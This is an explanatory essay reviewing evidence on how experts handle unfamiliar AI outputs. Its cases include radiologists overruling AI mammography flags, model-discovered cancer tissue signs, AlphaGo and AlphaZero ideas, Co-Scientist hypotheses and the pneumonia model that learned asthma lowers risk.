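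The second readers dismissed 13 of 316 correct first readings, and all 13 came from the AI. If the correct readings were split about evenly between the AI and the humans, the second readers dismissed roughly 8% of the AI's and none of their colleagues'. In six of the 13 cases, they had not been told that the marks came from an AI, so something about the marks themselves probably put them off, though 13 cases are too few to rule out an effect of the label. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. The AI also raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, sometimes on the same woman, and its boxes may have fitted the tumours poorly.

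Some suspicion of the AI was useful. The second readers corrected a mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew that the marks came from the AI, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. Increasing their trust in the AI could lead them to dismiss fewer cancers but also to correct fewer mistakes.

Faint signs probably explain a large share of the wrongful rejections. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that 82 of 119 interval cancers showed no abnormality even when radiologists re-examined the mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers*, radiologists found no sign in 19 of 46 cancers and considered only eight to be clear misses. The AI marked the right place in 16 of the 46 and the wrong place in 11. When a reader sees nothing inside a correct box, the box gives her no reason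 to change her mind, however much she trusts the system. Warren and colleagues suggest that their readers may not have been able to see why the AI recommended a recall.

The human arm of Warren's study also supports this explanation. When a human colleague had flagged an interval or next-round cancer, the pairs still overruled the flag about 59% of the time, which distrust of AI cannot account for. Yet some overlooked cancers are clear on a second look. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, 14 radiologists reviewed cancers that the AI had caught and a person had missed, and they gave a rating of "very likely" malignant about a third of the time. Every case they reviewed was a cancer, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be in a screening clinic.

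Readers also overruled the AI because of earlier mammograms, which the AI systems in the London and Scottish studies did not use for comparison. A spot that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one. In GEMINI, the senior readers gave the absence of notable change as the reason for 53.6% of their dismissals. In the London study, 75% of the women with cancer for whom the pairs overruled the AI had earlier images, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm.

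This is a sensible use of expert knowledge, drawing on information the model lacked, and it will usually be right. But it could mislead readers when a cancer grows too slowly to look different after three years. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because the French radiologists dismissed correct flags even though they had no earlier images.

Readers may also feel pressure to keep recalls down. Of the 8,732 cases that Warren's readers arbitrated, 8,148 were women without cancer, so not recalling the woman was correct 93% of the time. The final recall rates also suggest that readers may be used to recalling a certain number of women. Before arbitration, readers had flagged 9.4% of women in the human arm and 12.7% in the AI arm, but after it the pairs had recalled 4.2% and 3.9%.

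The same figures could arise if readers judged every image by one fixed standard and most of the AI's extra flags fell below it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing readers the same cancers with the same marks and varying only the number of false alarms in the rest of the batch. If readers overruled more correct flags when false alarms were common, the signs in the image could not explain the difference.

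## Have models found valid signs in medical images that specialists did not recognise?

When the London screening readers overruled a correct mark, they could not tell from the box on the mammogram whether the model had found a sign that radiologists do not teach or only a faint example of one they do. Researchers can look for new signs by training a model on patients' later outcomes instead of specialists' labels, because this training does not tie the model to the signs specialists already use. The best-documented discovery made this way concerns bowel cancer.

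### Tumour cells next to fat

After a surgeon removes a bowel tumour, a pathologist examines slices of it under a microscope to help estimate the patient's prognosis. The estimate matters most in stage II, when the cancer has not reached the lymph nodes, and stage III, when it has. Only a minority of stage II patients benefit from chemotherapy after surgery, and doctors have trouble telling which ones.

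Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, developed a model using 3,652 stage II and III cases from the Medical University of Graz in Austria. One network outlined the tumour on each slide. A second computed a risk score for each case from 16 random patches of the outlined areas. Its only labels were when each patient died of colorectal cancer or, for those who had not, how long doctors had followed them. Training raised the scores of patients who died early relative to the scores of those who outlived them.

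The model predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.70 on 1,239 other cases from the same years and 0.69 on 738 more recent cases. Those results are only moderately good, but the model's scores did not simply duplicate the pathology report, since nine standard facts, including age, tumour grade and depth of growth, accounted for 18% of the variation in them.

Wulczyn and Liu (2023) recall in *Learning from deep learning* that common explanation methods gave no clear insight into the rest. The team therefore used another model, trained to judge which images look alike, to sort the patches into 200 groups, and calculated each group's average risk score. The amount of each kind of patch in a patient's slides accounted for 73% to 80% of the variation in the scores. One group had an average score of 2.76, far above the next highest at 0.97.

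Three pathologists reviewed sample patches from the ten groups that best accounted for the scores. They described the highest-scoring group as small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to a substantial amount of fat. The team named this the tumor adipose feature, or TAF. The amount of TAF alone predicted survival almost as well as the whole model, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68.

People could learn to recognise TAF. Five people judged whether each of 200 patches contained it. The two pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the three non-pathologists were right 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5% of the time. Five people are too few to compare the groups, but recognising TAF clearly did not require years of experience with a microscope.

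*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, by L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, then tested whether pathologists could use TAF to predict patients' outcomes. Two pathologists in Monza, Italy, studied the published examples and then scored the slides of 258 patients without knowing their outcomes. In 90% of cases, they agreed on whether TAF was widespread. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 on ordinary slides for tumour cells inside small vessels, a sign that pathologists already assess routinely.

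The table gives hazard ratios, which compare death rates over time. A ratio of 1.55 means that patients with the sign died at a 55% higher rate than those without it, after adjustment for cancer stage.

| TAF score | Death from any cause (95% confidence interval) | Death from colorectal cancer (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Several places or widespread, against less | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
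| One place, against none | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several places, against none | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread, against none | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

All the visible extra risk was in the 63 patients with widespread TAF. The figures for colorectal cancer deaths are imprecise because only 36 patients died of the disease. Google, which had helped develop the original model, paid for part of the study and took part in its design.

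### The pathologists who had already noticed it

Five months after the Graz paper, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, published a nearly identical sign that they had noticed during routine diagnosis. Bowel tumours usually provoke a scar-like reaction in the tissue they invade. Martin, Grosser and colleagues (2021), in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, observed that aggressive tumours often grow straight into fat without provoking this reaction. They called a tumour SARIFA-positive if at least one gland, or a cluster of at least five tumour cells, directly touched fat cells at the tumour's edge. Checking a slide took 21 seconds on average.

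The Augsburg team tested SARIFA on 449 patients in two groups. In the first group, patients with SARIFA died of colon cancer at 3.5 times the rate of the others after adjustment for the known risk factors (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.1). In the second group, which had a shorter follow-up, SARIFA did not independently predict overall survival or the spread of the cancer.

The two teams later compared their signs in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024). They found SARIFA in 117 of 175 published TAF patches and in none of 125 patches without TAF. Most of the mismatches showed tumour cells near fat but with other tissue in between. This looser form of TAF may matter little for survival. Among 138 cancers without direct contact between tumour and fat, the 45 that had TAF did not have significantly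 worse survival, although a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect. If the result holds up, the pathologists' definition is the more precise of the two.

More evidence now supports SARIFA. A meta-analysis by Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, of seven groups totalling 5,932 patients found a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (1.55 to 2.01). Every study in it used old records, and some of the pathologists who developed the sign also wrote the meta-analysis. As of 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue sign in routine practice that a deep-learning model had first discovered.

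### Breast tissue, knees, eyes and prostates

An earlier example comes from breast cancer, which pathologists grade by the appearance of the cancer cells. In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, Beck and colleagues (2011) used software to measure 6,642 features of the cancer cells and the connective tissue around them. The resulting score predicted survival among 248 patients in the Netherlands and 328 in Vancouver, independently of the standard risk factors. Three connective-tissue features were more strongly linked to survival than the cancer-cell features in the model.

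Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally severe. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict patients' own reports of pain from their knee X-rays. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that 2,877 people were used for training and 1,295 for validation. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to have a visible cause in the knee rather than a cause outside it, such as stress, but the study did not produce a named sign that a radiologist could learn.

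People learned new signs in a study of retinal photographs, which show the back of the eye. A team led by Ipek Oruc at the University of British Columbia used a network trained to tell men's retinas from women's, according to the university's Centre for Brain Health. The researchers used the network's behaviour to identify 14 possible differences. Nine gave significant results, and the team verified five. For example, men's retinas had more blood vessels and a darker ring around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

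The team then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without expertise. Both groups scored about 50%, which is chance, before the lesson and about 66% after it. The ophthalmologists' experience with retinas gave them no visible advantage either time.

The last case concerns men whose prostate biopsies looked benign. These biopsies take only 10 to 12 thin cores of tissue, so they can miss a tumour. Chelebian, Avenel and colleagues collected the slides of 232 such men from a hospital in Umeå, Sweden, for *Discovery of tumour indicating morphological changes in benign prostate biopsies through AI* (2025). All the men had raised levels of PSA, a blood protein that can indicate prostate cancer. Half were diagnosed with cancer within 30 months, and the others stayed cancer-free for at least eight years.

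The researchers trained a model to identify men who later had a clinically significant cancer. In a test group of 43, it flagged 11 of the 12 men who did and 10 of the 31 who did not. The patches it relied on often had more collagen and less smooth muscle around the glands. All the men came from one hospital, and inflammation might produce similar changes. However, *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* describes an earlier model by Liu and colleagues that also detected 70% of the highest-grade cancers from benign cores and clinical information.

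### Rejected, overlooked or never considered?

Specialists might have considered a sign that a model found and judged it meaningless, overlooked it while examining the same images for the same purpose, or never had a reason to look for it. Only the first case fits the popular account that models discover what experts refuse to believe.

| Sign | What specialists had done with it |
|---|---|
| Bowel tumour next to fat | Most overlooked it. They recorded how deeply the tumour had grown but not whether its cells touched fat. The Augsburg pathologists noticed it themselves. |
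| Connective tissue in breast cancer | Overlooked in grading, which covers only the cancer cells. |
| Unidentified features of painful knees | Overlooked in grading. |
| Sex differences in the retina | Never considered in ordinary practice, since a doctor can learn a patient's sex without a photograph of the eye. |
| Changes in benign prostate tissue | Overlooked in routine reading, though researchers had already proposed them as a warning sign. |

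None of the five cases is a documented example of a specialist rejecting a valid sign. The knee study comes closest, because a doctor who trusted the standard grade could have concluded that a patient's pain didn't come from the joint. But that doctor would be rejecting the patient's account, and no radiologist in the study saw a new feature and called it meaningless.

The headline of Uppsala University's announcement about the prostate study, *AI can find cancer pathologists miss*, presents an overlooked sign as a failure by experts. The announcement reports that the AI found signs of cancer in more than 80% of samples from men who later developed it, but leaves out the false alarms in 26% of the other samples. If the needles missed the tumours, as the researchers suppose, the pathologists were right that the sampled tissue was benign. The idea behind the study also came from people. Anders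 Bergh, one of its authors, had already shown with colleagues that a prostate tumour in rats alters the normal tissue around it.

These studies gave specialists little opportunity to reject the signs that models found. The pathologists in the Graz study described the fatty patches after the model had linked them to early death, and the team asked them what the patches showed, not whether the link was believable. Most documented wrongful rejections concern individual patients, such as the women with cancer whose AI flags the London readers overruled. Specialists may seldom reject valid new signs, or researchers may seldom ask them early enough for them to do so.

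### How to tell a new sign from a shortcut

Some models predict from an ordinary tissue slide whether a tumour has a particular gene mutation, which normally requires a molecular test. If they work, they must be using signs that pathologists cannot read. But an unfamiliar feature may predict an outcome only because it accompanies something else.

In a March 2026 paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Dawood and colleagues tested leading models of this kind on samples from more than 8,000 patients with breast, bowel, lung or womb cancer. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* gives the example of mutations in BRAF, a gene involved in cancer. These mutations often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), a pattern of DNA errors that builds up in tumours that cannot repair their DNA properly. A model can therefore score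 well at predicting BRAF mutations by detecting MSI.

A stratified test reveals this by grouping tumours that are alike in the suspected feature and measuring the model's performance within each group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and the BRAF mutation is present in 100 of those 200 and in 40 of the other 800. A model that detects MSI perfectly but detects no other sign of the BRAF mutation gives every MSI tumour a high score and every other tumour a low one.

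| Tumours tested | With the mutation | Without it | AUC for BRAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 140 | 860 | 0.80 |
| MSI only | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| No MSI | 40 | 760 | 0.50 |

These numbers are invented, but Dawood and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, whose accuracy fell substantially within groups such as MSI-positive tumours or high-grade breast cancers. They also compared the models with simple predictions based on the tumour grade that pathologists already assign. On some tasks, the models were right just over 80% of the time, and the grade-based predictions were right about 75% of the time.

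MSI is a real property of the tumour, unlike a hospital's metal token, so a model that relies on it can work at many hospitals. But it makes wrong predictions for patients whose tumours have one feature without the other, and they could receive the wrong drug. A sign used only to predict survival has an easier standard to meet. It must add to what doctors already know, and continue to do so in new patients, but it doesn't have to cause the outcome.

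TAF might predict survival only because it indicates deep growth. A bowel tumour reaches the surrounding fat only after growing through the muscle of the bowel wall, and pathologists already know that deep growth is dangerous. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only T3 tumours, which have all grown past the muscle to a similar depth, and TAF still predicted survival. Adding the full model's score to the nine standard facts raised the AUC by 0.055 in one validation set and 0.038 in the other, so the score added some new information, but not much.

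A stratified test can rule out only the alternative explanations that someone has thought of and recorded data on. The Graz team had no data on MSI, BRAF or tumour budding (small groups of cancer cells breaking away at the edge). Others have since checked SARIFA against all three. In *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival*, which covered 1,876 Finnish patients, SARIFA's hazard ratios for death from the cancer were 1.75 and 2.09 after adjustment for these and other factors. The same kind of check matters for the knee study because networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and a pain score that partly tracked race would shrink the racial gap without measuring any damage to the joint. If the score also predicts pain among patients of the same race, race cannot explain that prediction.

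Having people score the sign by eye also guards against imaging artefacts. The Monza pathologists used glass slides and an ordinary microscope, so a quirk of the scanner in Graz could not have produced their result. Artefacts were a real concern, because one of the ten groups of patches that best accounted for the model's scores consisted of out-of-focus images, which were associated with lower risk. These patches also contained mostly low-grade tumour, which may be what the model responded to. A pathologist knows that blur in a scan does not improve survival, but a reviewer who accepted every unfamiliar group as a discovery would have accepted blur as a sign of lower risk.

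### The surprises that nobody reports

Researchers publish the surprising features they confirm and often leave the rest unreported. Many features will also look promising by chance. If none of 200 groups of patches had any real connection with survival, about ten would still pass a significance test at the usual 5% level.

Even valid signs tend to look stronger at first than they are, because a sign is more likely to attract attention when chance has inflated its early results. L'Imperio and colleagues planned their study around a hazard ratio of 2.5, based on earlier data, and found 1.55. SARIFA's first hazard ratio was 3.5, and the pooled figure is 1.77.

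The retina study is unusual in reporting its failures. Only five of the 14 differences that the researchers tested passed verification. SARIFA has also been less successful in prostate cancer. In the only study so far, of 301 men, the hazard ratio for death was 1.29 (confidence interval 0.76 to 2.20), so the sign may have no link to survival in that cancer. Mikhaleva, Martynova and colleagues (2026), in *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer*, warn of possible publication bias in a small literature with mostly positive results. The meta-analysis of bowel cancer included too few studies to test for this bias.

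The published successes show that models can find valid signs that most specialists do not use, but they do not show how often an unfamiliar feature turns out to be valid. If one in 20 does, a pathologist who dismissed them all would be right 19 times out of 20, yet journals might report only the valid one.

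## Can experts judge a model's new idea before it has been tested?

The pathologists who described the fatty patches in bowel tumours saw them only after the model had linked them to early death. But an expert reviewing a model's strategy or hypothesis often has to judge it before anyone knows how it will turn out. This is easiest to study in board games, because the result is known within hours and nobody disputes it.

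### A move that looked like a mistake

In March 2016, the DeepMind program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early. Michael Redmond, a commentator with the highest professional rank, called it a very strange move, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play there at about 1 in 10,000.

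AlphaGo won the game. The win alone doesn't prove the move was good, since AlphaGo might have won without it, but players came to admire the move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls it "an exceptionally strong, novel idea".

In the fourth game, AlphaGo again played moves that looked like mistakes to the commentators. This time they were mistakes, and Lee won. A commentator who had learned from move 37 to trust the program's odd moves would have been wrong two games later.

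### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Move 37 is one famous example, chosen because it worked. Schut and colleagues systematically searched AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas that it used and people did not. They wanted to know if top players could learn these ideas.

When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, with 16,384 entries in one of the layers the team used. The team treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, given by a second list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in the position.

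To find a direction, the team used AlphaZero's own planning. Before it moves, the program explores many possible continuations and prefers one. The team looked for a v that gave the preferred continuation a higher score than an inferior one at every step:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's internal state after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its state after t moves of the inferior one. Many directions can satisfy this, so the team chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. They searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because the stronger version had probably learned something the weaker one lacked.

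Most of the resulting directions were useless or already known, so the team applied two filters, neither of which used expert opinion. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The team took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same early version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second kept a concept only if the directions typical of AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than the directions typical of grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

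Four grandmasters, who all held or had held a world title, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After the first set, they saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, with no explanation in words. They finished with new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
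| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they improved from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to move his bishop to a good central square, as any coach would advise. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. Several moves later, that weakness justified giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which would have lost the game if the pawn had not advanced.

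The first round shows how often some of the best players in the world failed to choose a strong move, but they may still have seen it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, notes that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, which is closer to wrongly rejecting the move than to overlooking it. In the smothered-mate experiment, by contrast, the familiar solution kept players from finding the better one.

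The gains are weaker evidence. Only four players took part, and each saw a different set of concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who practised on other puzzles, although the team had run that comparison with the early version of AlphaZero. The players may have learned only to expect an unnatural answer. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely in players who routinely look for hidden ideas.

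Once the grandmasters saw the continuation, they could also work through Black's replies and satisfy themselves that the plan was sound. Scientists usually can't check an idea this way. A biologist who reads a model's hypothesis may have to wait a year for the result of an experiment.

### Three drug targets against two

Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue that can lead to liver failure. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, studies whether drugs could prevent it by changing how cells package and read their DNA. He put this question to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several copies of a language model propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and several of its tests.

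The AI proposed three types of protein as drug targets. For comparison, Peltz picked two others from the literature. His team then tested drugs against all five in organoids, tiny clusters of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) report the results in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Did they reduce fibrosis? |
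|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | AI | 1 | Yes |
| BRD4 | AI | 3 | Yes, all three |
| DNMT1 | AI | 1 | No, and the drug was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | No |

Peltz had good reasons to choose EZH2 and SMARCA2/4. Drugs against EZH2 had reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment, and SMARCA2/4 interacts with proteins that are active in scarred livers. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) reports that he chose these targets because they had more published support. The AI's HDAC drug, a cancer medicine called vorinostat, had very little. Peltz found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, of which seven mentioned vorinostat and two had tested it directly.

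It is tempting to conclude that the literature misled the expert, but five targets are far too few to show that. If two of the five were bound to work and the AI had chosen its three at random, both successes would still have been on its list three times in ten. The contest was also uneven. Peltz was choosing targets other than the AI's, so the two that worked were not available to him. He tested each of his with a single drug, and a good target can fail because the drug is poor. (The AI's successes didn't depend on extra attempts, since all three BRD4 drugs worked.)

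The organoids also only partly show whether a target would work in patients. They contain no immune cells, which matter in liver disease. The team also added the drugs at the same time as the chemical that triggers scarring, so the experiment tested prevention, while most patients already have scars. A target that fails in this system might still work in a person, and it is at least as common in drug development for a target to work in the lab and then fail in people.

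Peltz told Dolan that the AI's answer surprised him because he was writing a grant application on the same subject. He ran the experiment rather than rejecting the idea, which is the main thing one could ask of an expert with an unfamiliar idea. The case suggests that counting supporting papers can be a poor way to choose among untested ideas, since a target may have few papers simply because few people have looked at it.

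### An answer the scientists already had

José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by using parts from viruses. One family of them builds its own shell, or "head", to carry the DNA, but lacks the tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the contents. A tail usually fits only one species or strain, yet identical copies of this DNA turn up in many species. After years of experiments, the team discovered that the tailless heads leave the cell and attach to tails from different viruses.

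Before publishing, the researchers put the same question to Co-Scientist. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* recounts that the system returned five ranked explanations within two days, and that the first was essentially theirs. Startled, Penadés emailed Google to ask whether the system had access to his computer, which it did not. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) adds that some of the other explanations opened new lines of research in the laboratory.

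The system had a good deal of help. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that it received the research question, an introduction and a list of references. People who already knew the answer had prepared all three, and even careful authors may leave clues in what they choose to mention. One of the inputs was a 2023 paper by the team that described how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, so the system already had much of the answer. Penadés has said that everything it needed was already published in separate pieces.

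The 2023 paper did not contain the last step. The researchers then wrongly believed that the heads could take tails only from a virus infecting the same cell, which made the spread between species very hard to explain. Dolan credits the AI with being free of the team's initial assumptions. It may have been, but it may also have missed the supposed limit by mistake. Ignoring a constraint helps when the constraint is false, but otherwise it produces a hypothesis that an expert would rightly reject. One success cannot show which happens more often.

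The case also provides little evidence about whether experts can judge a new idea, because Penadés and Costa had already proved the top hypothesis when they recognised it as correct. Showing it to them in 2023 would have been a more interesting experiment, but nobody can now find out whether they would have seen at once what they had missed or objected that the tails have to come from the same cell.

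### Research ideas before and after the work

Both Co-Scientist cases began with an idea that turned out well. To learn how well experts judge untested ideas, researchers need to collect the judgments first and then test the ideas whether or not the experts liked them.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one research proposal each, and had a language model generate others on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing the source. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the humans', by 5.64 to 4.84 on a ten-point scale.

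In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas that came from either an AI or people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's ideas lost their earlier lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

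The second set of scores is also expert opinion, so this is only partly a check against outcomes. But the reviewers now had experimental results and could see whether a method had worked. Reviewers may judge a finished paper more strictly than a proposal, but that would lower the scores of both groups. Scores for the AI's ideas fell further, which suggests that the first reviewers had been too generous to those ideas in particular.

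One reason may be the way the system chose its ideas. It drafted about 4,000 for each topic, most of them near-duplicates, and kept those that an automated judge ranked highest. The team had picked that judge for how well it predicted past conference reviewers' decisions. Suppose a reviewer's score reflects merit and luck equally. Ideas that score two points above average will then be, on average, only one point better than average. Someone who submits her only idea is as likely to be unlucky as lucky, but a system that submits the highest-ranked of thousands will mostly submit lucky ones. The more drafts it chooses from, the more the scores of its chosen ideas will exceed their merit.

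The ideas came from a 2024 model, and current models may well produce better research. That alone would not solve the problem, because a better model can also write proposals that look better to reviewers than they are.

Gottweis and colleagues asked experts for a similar judgment of Co-Scientist. On 11 biomedical problems, the experts who had posed the problems ranked its proposals against those of three other models. Co-Scientist had the best average rank of the four, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), but ranking them at random would give 2.5. Nobody tested the proposals afterwards, so the experts' slight preference can't be checked.

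### Predicting how an experiment will come out

Researchers can also test experts' foresight using completed experiments that the experts haven't read about. Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, showed participants two versions of a study's abstract, the original and a coherent version with changed findings. The 171 neuroscientists picked the original 63.4% of the time, and language models averaged 81.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Among the fifth of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise on the topic, accuracy rose only to 66.2%.

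The models may have had an advantage unrelated to neuroscience. The altered passages had a different writer from the rest of the abstract, and a language model is very good at detecting text that doesn't quite fit. The experts' own score was better than chance, but at that rate they would still misjudge more than a third of the results in their field.

The cases that were difficult for experts also differed from those that were difficult for models. The correlation in difficulty between experts and models was about 0.15, compared with about 0.75 between one model and another. Both the neuroscientists and the models were right more often when their confidence was higher.

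*Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), an older study that did not involve language models, helps explain what goes wrong when individual experts predict. DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort on a dull typing task. The average forecast was close to the truth and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters, so most of their errors must have cancelled out, with some guessing too high and others too low. Academic rank, field and number of citations did not predict who would be accurate.

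### Too harsh, too kind or too noisy?

If experts were generally too harsh on unfamiliar ideas from models, those ideas would do better than the experts expected. Move 37 fits this pattern, as do the chess moves that grandmasters considered and passed over. But these examples come from programs that were already stronger than any human, and the researchers selected the chess ideas because AlphaZero played them. In that setting, an unfamiliar idea is usually good, so almost any scepticism will look excessive.

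Most new ideas in science fail, and a language model can produce thousands that sound plausible. The best available evidence, from Si and colleagues, suggests that experts rate a model's research proposals too highly. Unlike an unusual move in Go, the proposals used the field's own vocabulary and methods, which may have made them seem more promising than they were.

Noise in reviewers' scores may be a larger problem than a shared tendency to be too harsh or too kind. Si, Yang and Hashimoto split the reviewers of each proposal into two groups and used one group's scores to pick the best and worst ideas. The other group agreed only about 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Reviewers who disagree that much can't all be too harsh or all too kind. Averaging more reviewers would reduce this kind of error, as it did for DellaVigna and Pope, but it wouldn't correct a belief they all hold,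 such as the one about viral tails in 2023.

None of these studies separated out the ideas that experts expected to fail because they contradicted something the field believes. Testing experts' judgment of such ideas would require a large set of model-generated hypotheses, a record of which ones experts rejected and why, and a laboratory willing to pay to test the rejected ones. Finding that laboratory is the hard part, since laboratories normally use their experts' judgment to decide which experiments to fund, and so seldom learn which rejected ideas would have worked.

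## What happens when a model is changed to agree with expert knowledge?

An expert who disagrees with a model can overrule it case by case or have it changed to agree with her. A mistaken change can do more damage than a single mistaken override because it affects every later case. In the best-known example, a pneumonia model from the 1990s, the experts were right.

### A true pattern that would have endangered patients

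In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a fixed weight. But the team decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

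*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one system produced rules that people could read, including a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a talk that asthma patients also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

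In an invented example, 5% of asthma patients die when given intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly learns the 5% death rate for asthma patients. The hospital then sends asthma patients home because their predicted risk is low, but without intensive care 20% of them die.

Under the same care, asthma patients at these hospitals would keep surviving more often, so asthma is a valid sign of low risk for forecasting deaths under that care. Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model correct for an insurer, which wants that forecast. Asthma is not a valid sign of low risk for deciding who receives care, because the decision changes the treatment that led to the higher survival. Withholding treatment from asthma patients to measure their risk without it would be unethical, so the objection had to rest on medical knowledge.

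The researchers knew how to remove the asthma pattern from the neural networks too, but they worried because they could not see what else the networks had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients and found that it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of low risk. The original team had found the asthma pattern in a readable rule but had not noticed these other two. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of these data, estimates that asthma lowered the odds of death by 20% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%.

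### Redrawing a curve by hand

The readable model was a generalized additive model, which scores each feature separately and adds up the scores:

s = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

The model converts the total, s, into a probability of death with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at and redraw without changing the others. Some versions, including this one, add terms for pairs of features. This readable model performed slightly better than two methods that people cannot read, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.846 and 0.849.

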